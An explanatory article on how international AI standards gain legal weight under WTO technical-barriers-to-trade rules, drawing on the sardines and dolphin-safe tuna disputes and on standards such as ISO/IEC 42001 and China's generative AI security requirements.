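# International recognition of AI evaluation and safety standards in trade and regulatory regimes

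## Standards, regulations and trade rules

A standard is internationally recognised when governments, courts or trade bodies treat it, rather than a rival, as the common reference on its subject. Standards cover subjects such as bolt threads, mattress flammability and, since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI), where they address how to test AI systems and how companies that build or use them should manage the risks. Recognition has legal weight because the more than 160 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must use "relevant international standards" as a basis for their product regulations, subject to exceptions. A government that departs from a recognised standard may have to explain why to its trading partners. These standards are often written by committees of engineers employed by companies, so governments that follow them adopt choices those engineers made.

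### A painted toy and a hiring tool

A painted toy can illustrate the main legal terms. A *standard* is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes and is not mandatory. An engineers' association might publish one covering a toy's sharp edges, small parts and paint, and a toymaker could choose not to follow it. A *technical regulation* is a mandatory government rule on product characteristics or related processes. *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a handbook by WTO staff, gives the example of a legal limit on lead in toy paint. In the United States that limit is 90 parts per million, and selling a toy that exceeds it is illegal. *Conformity assessment* is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a regulation or standard. For the toy, a laboratory scrapes off some paint, measures the lead and issues a report.

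A technical regulation is mandatory and a standard is voluntary, regardless of how strict either is or who wrote it. WTO judges treat a document as a technical regulation only if it applies to an identifiable product or group of products, lays down at least one characteristic of that product, and requires compliance. Rules about labels, packaging or paint can all qualify. Governments also choose how much proof of compliance to demand. The WTO handbook explains that certification by an outside body tends to cost more than a supplier's own declaration, so a government may reserve it for products that could do serious harm.

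The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must run quality and risk management systems even after the product is on the market, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business. That legal duty is a regulation, while ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 document on how an organisation should manage its AI, is a standard on the same subject. An organisation that adopts the standard has to show, among other things, that it can evaluate and reduce risks and that it keeps good records about its data. A conformity assessment, required before the sale, checks that the provider has met the legal duty. Separately, an independent auditor can check the company against ISO/IEC 42001.

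A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and get the same result each time, but no comparable test exists for the fairness of a hiring tool. Much of the checking therefore covers the company's procedures and paperwork. Trade rules developed around goods like the toy, and lawyers disagree about how far, if at all, they apply to software.

### When a law refers to a voluntary document

For most of its history, F963, a toy safety standard from the standards body ASTM International, was voluntary for American toymakers. In 2008 Congress passed a consumer safety act that made the standard's provisions binding without changing their wording. Legislators often make existing standards binding because this spares them from writing technical detail that they may not understand and would have to keep up to date.

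The European Union prefers a gentler method. The law states a broad goal, such as safety for children, and officials accept compliance with a named standard as good evidence that a product meets it. A standard written for this purpose at the request of the European Commission is called a harmonised standard. It creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may take another route, but most prefer not to because they would then have to prove compliance without that presumption.

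Only a document that the law recognises gives a company the presumption of conformity. ICC points out that AI standards from ISO, IEEE and similar bodies remain purely voluntary in Europe unless the European standards organisations adopt them. A company can therefore hold a respected international certificate for its hiring tool and still lack the presumption.

Pressure to meet standards comes from buyers as well as from the law. Public bodies write standards into their purchasing contracts, and large private buyers demand them from suppliers. A supplier who would lose a contract may see little difference between a voluntary standard and a compulsory one. In the WTO, some developing countries have complained that private buyers' standards multiply quickly and go beyond what regulations require, and that governments never have to report them because no law enforces them.

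ICC wants governments to refer to standards more, and to accept compliance with a standard as enough to satisfy the law. Its members would benefit because they help write many of these standards and would face fewer conflicting national rules. In its paper, ICC accepts that standards cannot extend regulation or replace the role of governments. It also accepts that some participants use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests, which is a reason to ask who sits on the committees.

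### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards on most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets electrical and electronic ones. Each country has one member, which may be a government agency, as in China, or a private non-profit organisation, as in the United States. In the IEC, the member is a National Committee, which has one vote regardless of the country's size and picks the experts who represent national interests. About 20,000 experts from companies, universities and governments take part in some 1,450 working groups, according to the IEC's *The sum of many expert voices*. Countries therefore vote on standards drafted largely by company employees. ISO and the IEC share a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, which developed ISO/IEC 42001.

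The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, dates from 1865 and is older than either. Its full members are 194 states (ITU, 2022). Unusually for a UN agency, it also lets companies join. More than 800 companies and other organisations and over 150 academic institutions belong to it and contribute to its standards through study groups on particular topics.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with no national delegations. IEEE SA (2022), a leaflet from its standards arm, tells governments that anyone in the world can take part in developing its standards. In some IEEE projects the voting members are organisations with one vote each, so a multinational has the same voting power as a university or a user group. In response to critics who doubt that this is still an open process, IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards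 Development Process* argues that any entity or individual may join under the rules, though "open" has never meant free of charge.

ASTM International, which published the toy standard, is similar. American engineers founded it in 1898 and at first worked on steel for railways. Individuals and firms from any country can now pay a membership fee and work in its committees.

Supporters of each design say theirs is more international. Where countries vote, a small state has a formal seat that no company can buy, but its experts may lack the money to attend. Where individuals and firms take part directly, a specialist in Nairobi can comment without waiting for a national committee. However, governments have no formal say, and firms from rich countries can afford to send more people. A WTO committee decision from 2000, known as the Six Principles, sets out how bodies should develop international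 standards, but WTO members have never agreed on a list of the bodies that qualify.

### The WTO and the route of a complaint

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) took effect on 1 January 1995, the day the WTO was established. It binds every WTO member, whereas an earlier code from 1979 bound only the governments that chose to sign it. The Agreement covers technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment for all agricultural and industrial goods, but not services or government purchasing specifications. A separate agreement covers food safety and plant and animal health measures. The TBT Agreement aims to let governments protect health, safety, the environment or national security without creating needless obstacles to trade or disguised protection for local producers. The TBT Committee, made up of all WTO members, oversees the Agreement and hears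 members' complaints about one another's rules.

WTO members usually object to each other's rules long before they start a formal dispute. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025) describes the process as an inverted pyramid, with informal talks outside the WTO at the wide top. A government that plans a rule with no international standard behind it must then notify other members, ordinarily while the text is still a draft, so that they can comment. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023) records that the European Union did this with its draft AI Act in 2021. If the comments change nothing, another member can raise a specific trade concern, which is a complaint in the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee short of a formal dispute. Other members may support the complaint, and the regulating government replies. Locks, a WTO staff lawyer, lists the usual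 objections to cybersecurity rules: they are vague or too broad, treat foreign firms worse, or depart from international standards.

Few measures reach a formal dispute, in which a panel decides whether they break the rules. By Lachmann's count, members had made over 61,000 notifications and raised 886 specific trade concerns in the TBT Committee by late 2025, but only 57 disputes had involved the Agreement, and only 11 of those had led to findings under it. Members had also raised a trade concern about each of the 11 measures, though in one case only after the dispute had begun.

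The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that discussion in the TBT Committee defuses most disagreements, though WTO staff present it that way. The Committee seldom marks a concern as resolved, members raise some concerns at every meeting for five years or more, and a government may stop raising a subject while still objecting to it. The Council for Trade in Goods, the Committee's parent body, recently asked members which of the concerns raised there had been settled, and they reported that close to half had been, wholly or partly. Nobody has done the same for the TBT Committee.

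Formal disputes have also lost much of their force. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has not functioned since the end of the 2010s, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the dispute unresolved because the Appellate Body has no members to hear it. Members still launched 13 new disputes on all subjects in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*. But they have raised trade concerns more often since the Appellate Body stopped work, and much of the pressure on regulators now comes from discussions in the Committee.

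Discussions in the Committee are less technical than their reputation suggests. Lachmann read the minutes on 47 concerns, raised up to mid-2025, about intangible aspects of digital products, such as software and security functions. China, the European Union and the United States figured prominently, and many exchanges on AI and cybersecurity read as political confrontation, with little sign of experts looking for common ground. Discussion of an AI rule that reaches the Committee is likely to be similarly political.

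### What an AI standard can settle

AI standards differ in what they can settle. Some explain how to run an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model or system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out methods for measuring how well a machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories, so that different laboratories can report comparable results. A laboratory using it might find that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of suitable applicants, but the standard gives no basis for deciding whether that rate is acceptable.

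Other standards cover how an organisation manages risk. They include ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guidance document on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define which risks it will accept, assess its systems against that definition and keep records that an auditor can inspect. The auditor certifies the management system. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk can therefore both pass, and a job applicant rejected by AI software can learn little about that software from the certificate.

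A standard can also set the minimum acceptable result. In February 2024, for example, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services such as chatbots. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The document is formally a recommendation, but it guides the security assessments that providers carry out for the Chinese regulator. Its list of unacceptable content includes breaches of "core socialist values", which helps to explain why no international committee has adopted the same pass mark.

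Standards that describe how to test or manage AI systems are far more common than standards that set a pass mark. The core set that ICC recommends to governments covers management systems, risk management, impact assessment and the measurement of data quality, and none of these documents sets a score that an AI system must reach. One reason is that engineers from rival countries can agree on how to count errors without agreeing on how many a society should tolerate, and the tolerable number is far higher for a film recommender than for a cancer scan. The firms on the committees also have little reason to accept a limit voluntarily. A regulator looking for an international safety threshold for AI will therefore mostly find instructions for measurement and management, and will have to get the threshold elsewhere.

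Toy safety has no single reference standard. ISO publishes ISO 8124, but European law gives weight to a European standard, EN 71, and American law names F963, so a manufacturer who sells everywhere has to study all three. AI standards are at an earlier stage, with ISO, the IEC, the ITU, IEEE, the European standards organisations and several industry groups all drafting at once. It remains open whose document will become the reference, and what regulators will still be free to decide for themselves when it does.

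## What trade rules require of regulators

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's TBT Agreement requires a government that regulates a product to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" its regulation, unless they would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to reach its goal. Article 5.4 sets a similar duty for testing and certification, with more reasons for departing from it, and Article 2.5 gives an advantage to governments that follow a standard closely. None of these articles obliges a government to copy a standard word for word, or to admit a product merely because it meets one.

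### When the duty begins

Article 2.4 applies where technical regulations "are required". *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes this wording as a trigger. The duty starts only when a government has decided to regulate, and the Agreement leaves that decision to the government. A country with no rules on AI in hiring can therefore ignore ISO/IEC 42001 without breaching Article 2.4.

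A relevant standard must also exist, or its completion must be "imminent", a term the Agreement does not define. A text weeks from publication would presumably count and a newly approved committee project would not, but AI standards can spend years between those stages. Where there is no standard, a government may write its own rule. In 2000, for example, the European Union defended its labelling of genetically modified food by arguing that no international method existed for detecting the modified DNA or protein. An AI regulator could make the same argument about any property of a model that has no agreed method of measurement.

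The TBT Agreement does not define "relevant" either. The WTO's food safety agreement names three bodies whose standards count, but the TBT Agreement has no such list. A government can therefore argue that a standard is irrelevant because it deals with something else or, under a separate test, that the body behind it does not qualify as international.

### Peru's sardines

The leading ruling on Article 2.4 is *European Communities* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body's report in a dispute between Peru and the EU about canned fish. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards for two United Nations agencies, adopted a standard for canned sardines that covered 21 species. The standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Canners could sell the other 20 species as "X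 sardines", where X was a country, a region, the species or its common name.

In 1989 the EU adopted a stricter rule that only *Sardina pilchardus* could be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard would have let its canners label the fish "Peruvian sardines", but the EU rule barred them from using the word "sardines" at all. Peru complained in 2001.

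The EU first argued that the duty did not reach its rule, which was more than five years older than the TBT Agreement. The judges disagreed, because WTO members must bring their existing laws into line with the agreement as well as their new ones. The panel that first heard the case had also reasoned that a government could otherwise escape a future standard by legislating before it appeared. This matters for AI because many governments are regulating while the standards are still in draft, and a rule that conflicts with no standard when it passes may conflict with one published years later.

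The EU also argued that the Codex standard was not relevant because it covered fish that the EU rule did not mention. The judges read "relevant" in its dictionary sense, as bearing upon the matter in hand. They reasoned that the EU rule affected the other species because it reserved for one species a name that canners might use for them all. They compared the EU's argument to saying that a law setting the driving age at 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

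Another objection was that only standards adopted by consensus should count. The TBT Agreement borrows many of its definitions from an ISO/IEC guide that includes consensus in its definition of a standard. The Agreement's own definition leaves consensus out, and a note adds that the Agreement also covers documents "not based on consensus". The judges concluded that the drafters had omitted it on purpose. In any event, the record did not show that Codex had acted without consensus. The ruling only interpreted the Agreement, and standards bodies can still require consensus in their own procedures. The Six Principles call for consensus procedures, so a body that ignored them would still be taking a risk.

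The main question was whether the EU had used the Codex standard "as a basis for" its rule. The EU argued that a "rational relationship" between the two was enough, and noted that it had adopted the clause of the standard that reserves the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel had applied a stricter test, under which the standard must be the regulation's principal constituent or fundamental principle. The WTO Appellate Body endorsed the panel's approach and spoke of "a very strong and very close relationship", but it declined to set a general test. It decided the case on the minimum condition that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts.

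It also held that a government must use every clause of a standard that bears on the matter it regulates, though it can disregard clauses on other subjects, such as the weight of the fish or the oil in the tin. The EU had kept the clause that favoured European fishermen and dropped the one that would have allowed fish to be sold as "Peruvian sardines". The judges found that this plainly contradicted the standard and ruled against the EU on this point.

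The ruling leaves regulators many options between copying a standard and contradicting it. Wijkström and McDaniels note that some laws reproduce a standard's wording, while others refer to it or treat it as guidance. Regulations that keep the standard and add to it are harder to judge. An added requirement may simply supplement the standard, or it may forbid something the standard expressly allows, as the EU's did. The judges did not have to decide at what point an addition becomes a contradiction.

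### Who has to prove that a standard is good enough

A government need not follow a relevant standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. In the sardines case, the panel explained, and the Appellate Body agreed, that an ineffective standard cannot achieve the result the government wants, while an inappropriate one is not suited to the purpose even if it would achieve the result. The purpose must also be legitimate. The Agreement lists several legitimate purposes, including national security and the protection of health, but others can qualify.

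The EU said its purposes were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and Peru accepted all three. The two sides disagreed about whether European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. If shoppers did, a tin of "Peruvian sardines" would mislead them and the Codex standard would not achieve the EU's purposes.

The panel required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, because the EU was relying on that exception and knew its own aims best. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this. It reasoned that the duty in Article 2.4 does not cover such cases in the first place, so they are not exceptions to it, and the complaining country has to show that the duty applies. Peru therefore had to prove both that the EU had not used the Codex standard as a basis and that the standard was effective and appropriate.

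The judges reasoned that a complainant can meet this requirement without having written the regulation, because it can request a justification under Article 2.5, put questions to the enquiry point that every member must maintain, and gather more information during the dispute. Peru objected that a government might answer such requests badly. The judges replied that WTO members must assume that other members act in good faith.

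Peru still won the case. The panel had looked at dictionaries, the regulations of several EU countries, a letter from the United Kingdom's Consumers' Association and the names Canadian exporters used for their herring. It concluded that "it has not been established" that consumers in most EU countries had always linked the word "sardines" only to the European species. That wording fits a burden of proof on the EU better than one on Peru, but the Appellate Body let the finding stand. In 2003 the EU changed its rule so that other species could be sold as sardines if the label gave their scientific name.

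Later complainants found the burden heavier. In a dispute over American meat labels, the United States wanted shoppers to know where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A Codex standard assigned origin by the place of slaughter alone, and the panel found that it could not give shoppers this information. In another dispute, over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, a panel found that the standard Mexico relied on served American aims only in part, so Mexico had not proved its case. (On appeal, the judges held that the standard was not an international one in the first place.)

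In both disputes, the standard covered a narrower question than the regulator's, and the regulator did not have to follow it. AI regulators will often be in this position. For example, an official who wants to know how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women will learn little from a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

Governments also defend departures by saying they want more protection than the standard gives. Mexico said this about lead in pottery, China about the security of wireless networks and the United States about lithium batteries on aircraft. The food safety agreement allows a country to exceed an international standard if a proper risk assessment supports the higher level. Article 2.4 has no such condition, so product regulators have somewhat more freedom, but they still need a purpose that the standard fails to serve.

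### Testing and certification

Article 5.4 applies when a government demands "positive assurance" that a product meets its requirements, for instance through a laboratory test before sale. It resembles Article 2.4 but is less strict for regulators.

| | Article 2.4 | Article 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Government measure | Technical regulations | Conformity assessment procedures |
| What the government must use as a basis | Relevant international standards | Relevant guides or recommendations from international standardizing bodies |
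| When it may depart | The standard is ineffective or inappropriate for its legitimate purpose | The guide is inappropriate for the country concerned |
| Reasons the text gives as examples | Climate, geography, technological problems | Those reasons, plus national security, deceptive practices, health, safety, the environment and weak infrastructure |
| Explanation | On request, under Article 2.5 | On request, as part of the exception itself |

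Article 5.4 lists national security among its reasons for not using an international guide, while the examples in Article 2.4 do not include it. Security is a legitimate purpose for a technical regulation too, so the difference lies only in the argument a government has to make. Under Article 2.4, the dispute is about whether the international standard would achieve the security aim, whereas under Article 5.4 a government can cite security directly as a reason why an international testing guide does not suit it. The list in Article 5.4 is also open-ended ("inter alia"). Article 5.4 therefore gives better support to a country that wants to test AI models for their usefulness to an attacker by methods it prefers not to publish, though the country must still explain its reasons when asked.

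### The reward for following a standard

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate purpose requires. Article 2.5 presumes that a regulation following an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to rebut the presumption. Wijkström and McDaniels call it a "safe haven", and governments whose regulations are challenged in the TBT Committee point to the standards they have followed.

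A regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade only if it is "in accordance with" an international standard and pursues a purpose that Article 2.2 names: national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, or the protection of health, safety, animals, plants or the environment. "In accordance with" requires a closer match than using the standard "as a basis". In the sardines case, the judges recalled an earlier food safety ruling in which they had distinguished measures "based on" a standard from measures that "conform to" it. A law against biased hiring software may well have a legitimate purpose, but fairness is not on the Article 2.2 list, so the law might follow a standard faithfully and still not qualify for the presumption. Even with the presumption, a government that copied a standard exactly but enforced it only against foreign firms would break Article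 2.1, which requires equal treatment for imports.

Australia invoked Article 2.5 to defend its plain packaging law, which banned logos and brand colours from cigarette packs, after several tobacco-producing countries complained. It claimed the presumption because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommend that governments consider plain packaging. In 2018 the panel refused the presumption because it was not persuaded that the guidelines amounted to an international standard for plain packaging. Australia still won because the complainants could not show that its law restricted trade more than necessary, and the Appellate Body upheld that result in 2020.

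The panel's finding suggests that not every respected international text on AI can protect a national law in a trade dispute. Broad principles on safe or trustworthy AI, even if a hundred governments have signed them, look more like the WHO guidelines than a standard for tinned fish. The finding also shows that a government can win its case without the presumption.

### Standards in the TBT Committee

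Wijkström and McDaniels, both on the WTO's staff, reviewed the 364 specific trade concerns that members had raised up to November 2012 and found that 129 involved international standards. About 90% of these were challenges, in which one member asked why another was not using a standard or accused it of breaking the rules. In most of the others, the regulating government cited a standard in its defence, or members complained that there was no standard to follow.

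The figure of 129 is generous because it includes every concern in which a delegation mentioned international standards, even in passing, and the paper describes its sorting as subjective. In most of the challenges, the responding government gave no clear reason for not using the standard. Others insisted that they were following it, admitted to departing from it deliberately, or rejected the body that had written it. In a dispute over lithium batteries, the United States rejected the UN aviation agency, arguing that it had ignored scientific evidence and decided by vote. Only a few of the exchanges ended with signs of agreement.

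Delegations referred to more than forty bodies. ISO came up in 30% of the concerns about standards, Codex in 19% and the IEC in 12%.

These numbers describe the Committee's first eighteen years. The total has more than doubled since, and members discussed 79 concerns at one meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). These newer figures count all concerns, so they do not show whether about a third still involve standards.

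### What a ruling is worth without an appeal court

With no judges on the Appellate Body, a losing government can stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the hundredth time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By then governments had made 25 such "appeals into the void", four in the past year, according to the WTO's legal affairs director (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). He added that many governments choose not to appeal so that the ruling can take effect.

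In 2020, some members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to send appeals against one another to arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, whose decisions are binding. When Cambodia joined in 2026, the arrangement reached 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil take part, but the United States does not. In late 2026 the WTO's Director-General was still urging Indonesia to join, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

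The strength of Article 2.4 therefore depends on which WTO members are in the dispute. If China challenged an EU rule on AI, the case could end in a binding ruling. If the United States challenged the same rule, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer hears appeals, and the United States could do the same if the EU challenged an American rule. The WTO's Director-General calls it a myth that the system has stopped working, and she has a point, since members had brought 55 new cases between the end of appeals and October 2026. In November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on American import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), although the United States could block any ruling by appealing. A panel report can still embarrass a government or strengthen its opponents at home.

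WTO disputes are also slow. Peru's dispute was quick and the Appellate Body was working at the time, but Peruvian canners still waited more than two years for a new EU rule. WTO remedies do not make up for sales lost in the meantime. An AI developer kept out of a market for two years would have replaced its product several times before its government won the case.

### An example: software that reads cancer scans

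Suppose a country requires software that looks for tumours in medical scans to pass a test before sale. A state laboratory runs the software on secret scans and rejects any product that misses more than 3% of tumours in either men or women. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure the performance of such classifiers. A foreign developer's product does well under that document, and the developer's government complains about the country's test. Lawyers dispute whether the TBT Agreement covers such software, but this example assumes that it does.

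The law contains two measures. The 3% limit is a technical regulation because it sets a characteristic the product must have, so Article 2.4 governs it. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets no maximum error rate, so the country has no international limit to use as a basis. It may choose 3%, or 1%, provided that it treats foreign and domestic products alike and restricts trade no more than patient safety requires.

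The laboratory test is a conformity assessment procedure under Article 5.4. The complainant could cite ISO/IEC TS 4213, but it would first have to show that this is a "guide or recommendation" under that article. The document is a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC publish when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard. After the sardines ruling, a lack of consensus would not by itself rule it out.

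The outcome would then depend on how the test differs from the document. If the laboratory uses the document's measures and adds separate counts for men and women, it has probably kept the document as a basis. If it calculates errors by its own formula, which the document rules out, the complainant can point to a contradiction, and the country will need a reason. The country has a fair reason to keep the scans secret, since developers could otherwise train their software on the test and sell a product that performs worse on patients. Article 5.4 lists both health and deceptive practices among the accepted reasons. The laboratory's own formula is harder to defend if its only effect is to make foreign results impossible to compare.

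Even if the country copied the document exactly, the laboratory's testing methods would still have to be no stricter than necessary, because the presumption in Article 2.5 covers technical regulations and does not mention testing procedures.

The country would have to notify the draft law, other members would ask about the formula in the TBT Committee, and the country might answer vaguely for several meetings. Unless both governments belonged to the interim appeal arrangement, a country that lost before a panel could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

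## How a standard qualifies as international

The TBT Agreement obliges governments to use relevant international standards but does not define "international standard". An annex defines some related terms and takes others from a glossary published by ISO and the IEC. In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body combined these definitions in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna. It held that an international standard must come from an international standardizing body, meaning one that has recognised activities in standardisation and whose membership is open to at least all WTO members.

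### The definitions

Annex 1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a voluntary document about products or processes, approved by a "recognized body", whose contents are "for common and repeated use". It defines an international body as one with membership "open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members". A body open to only some WTO members is regional, regardless of its name or how many countries it covers.

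The Agreement uses the 1991 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, a general glossary of standardisation, to define terms that the annex leaves out. Where the two texts conflict, the annex prevails. The glossary separates four kinds of entity that everyday language does not distinguish.

| Term in ISO/IEC Guide 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Body | A legal or administrative entity with specific tasks and composition |
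| Organization | A body whose members are other bodies or individuals, with its own constitution and administration |
| Standardizing body | A body with "recognized activities in standardization" |
| Standards body | A standardizing body that has the writing or approval of standards as a principal function under its statutes |

The glossary defines an international standard as one that an international "organization" adopts and makes available to the public, whereas the annex uses the word "body" throughout. The judges followed the annex, so an entity without a constitution or administration of its own can still issue an international standard. Setting standards need not be its main business either, so a fisheries commission or a medical association could qualify in principle.

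Neither text specifies how open a body must be or who must recognise its work. Both questions came up in the tuna case.

### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Some crews look for the dolphins, chase them and close a net around the whole group, a practice the industry calls "setting on" dolphins. The Mexican fleet often fishes this way, according to *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*, a press release from the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

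American law allowed shops to sell this tuna, but the tin could not carry a "dolphin-safe" label or mention dolphins, porpoises or marine mammals. Sellers could use the label on tuna that large net vessels caught in those waters only if the captain and an approved observer certified that no dolphin had died or been seriously injured when the crew caught the tuna, and that the crew had not deliberately set a net on dolphins at any point in the voyage.

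A regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), had a looser definition. Its parties agreed in 2001 that tuna was dolphin-safe if no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured in the catch, even if the crew had chased and encircled the animals. The United States nearly adopted a similar rule for these waters. Its Secretary of Commerce found that encirclement was doing no significant harm to depleted dolphin stocks, and this finding would have let such tuna carry the label. American courts overturned the finding because the best available science did not support it and the Secretary had not carried out the studies that the law required.

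Mexico challenged the label at the WTO in 2008, arguing among other things that the treaty's definition was a relevant international standard that the United States should have used. In 2011 a panel rejected this claim because the definition served American aims only in part, but it accepted that the definition was an international standard. The United States had won on this point but still appealed the finding that the definition was international. It argued that countries would otherwise have to base their regulations on standards they had no chance to shape.

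The WTO Appellate Body's report *United States* (2012) describes how the treaty admitted members. Signing closed on 14 May 1999, 25 months before the parties adopted the definition. After 1999 a country could join only if the existing parties invited it. The panel had thought the signing deadline unimportant because every state whose boats fished for tuna in the area during the signing period could have signed. The American lawyers replied that a country without a fishing fleet might still care about conservation or consumers.

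Mexico called the invitation a "formality", saying that no other country had asked to join and that the parties commonly invited observers, intending them to become members. The judges accepted that an invitation could be a formality, for example if it followed automatically once a country expressed interest, but Mexico had not shown that invitations worked this way. Both sides agreed that the parties decided on each invitation by consensus, so a single party could keep a country out. In a footnote, the judges noted the United States' remark that Mexico itself had had difficulty joining another fisheries commission, in the western and central Pacific.

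In US – Tuna II (Mexico), the WTO Appellate Body concluded that the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP) was not open to at least all WTO members, so its definition of "dolphin-safe" was not an international standard. The Appellate Body therefore did not need to decide whether the parties to a treaty form a "body", or whether their work on standards had been recognised.

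Mexico won the case on a different ground, that the American rules treated its tuna less favourably than other tuna. The United States changed the rules in 2016. According to USTR's *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (2018), the Appellate Body accepted the changed rules in December 2018, more than ten years after Mexico's complaint. That decision did not affect the ruling on openness.

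### What counts as recognition

The judges did not have to decide whether the AIDCP's work was "recognized", but they explained how to read the word. It can mean simply knowing that something exists or accepting it as valid, and they said they would bear both senses in mind. At a minimum, WTO members must know, or have reason to expect, that the body is engaged in standardisation. Evidence can come from governments or national standards bodies.

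The panel had treated the participation of the treaty's parties as evidence of recognition. The United States objected that this would make the word "recognized" redundant, because the people who write a standard always take part in writing it. The judges accepted participation as evidence, and as stronger evidence when more countries take part. But they said the participants' approval alone may not be enough, because the resulting duties fall on every WTO member.

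A body that has produced only one standard can qualify if, for instance, a large number of WTO members took part in developing the standard or accept it as valid. It also helps if governments and national standards bodies recognise the body's standards, but the standards need not be in wide use. The United States had argued that the plural "activities" required more than one standard, since governments would otherwise not know during drafting that a text was going to affect their legal duties. The judges instead read "activities" as the state of being active. In a young field such as AI, a new body could therefore qualify with its first document.

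A trade law blog post from the month of the *Tuna* ruling (2012) observed that the judges took a broad view of what sort of entity can write international standards but examined the quality of the standards more closely. The judges reasoned that the Agreement encourages developing international standards and has no list of approved bodies, which suggests that its drafters wanted new bodies to emerge. They also reasoned that an international standard can create duties for countries and help a government defend its regulations, so the process for writing one needs to be transparent and include a wide range of countries.

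The tuna ruling also made it less clear whether an international standard requires consensus. In the 2002 sardines case, the judges had held that a standard need not rest on consensus to fall under the Agreement. Ten years later, they noted that the Agreement and the glossary suggest there may be further procedural conditions for an *international* standard, but said they did not have to decide whether consensus was one of them.

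### How the Six Principles entered the test

The TBT Committee adopted the Six Principles in November 2000, during a periodic review of the Agreement. According to WTO (2017), a compilation of the Committee's decisions, members thought that a body could satisfy the Agreement's definition and still have no procedure for hearing from a wide range of interests, and that its standards might then harm trade. They wanted to "clarify and strengthen" the concept of an international standard. They considered the principles equally relevant to international guides on testing and certification.

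The legal weight of this decision was uncertain for years. The panel in the sardines case called it "a policy statement of preference" that did not control the meaning of Article 2.4. The judges in the tuna case gave it a higher status. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and the judges found that the Committee's decision could be one. WTO members, all of whom belong to the Committee, adopted the decision by consensus after the TBT Agreement, and its title and stated aims refer to the Agreement's provisions.

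The judges then treated the decision as settling the meaning of "open". A body must be open "at every stage of standards development", and it must not discriminate in law or in practice. A closed body that publishes a standard and then admits everyone has therefore not produced an international standard, and it would probably have to reopen the text with its new members present.

The judges treated compliance with the principles as evidence that a body's activities are "recognized". Japan had asked for a stricter rule, under which no standard could count as international if the body that wrote it had disregarded the Six Principles. The judges did not adopt that rule. They said that the influence of the decision that set out the principles depends, in a given case, on how specifically it bears on the term in question. A body that duplicates another's work, for example, is therefore not automatically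 disqualified.

### What each principle demands

If a standards body were writing a method for measuring how accurately AI software transcribes speech, the principles would affect its work from the first proposal to the last revision.

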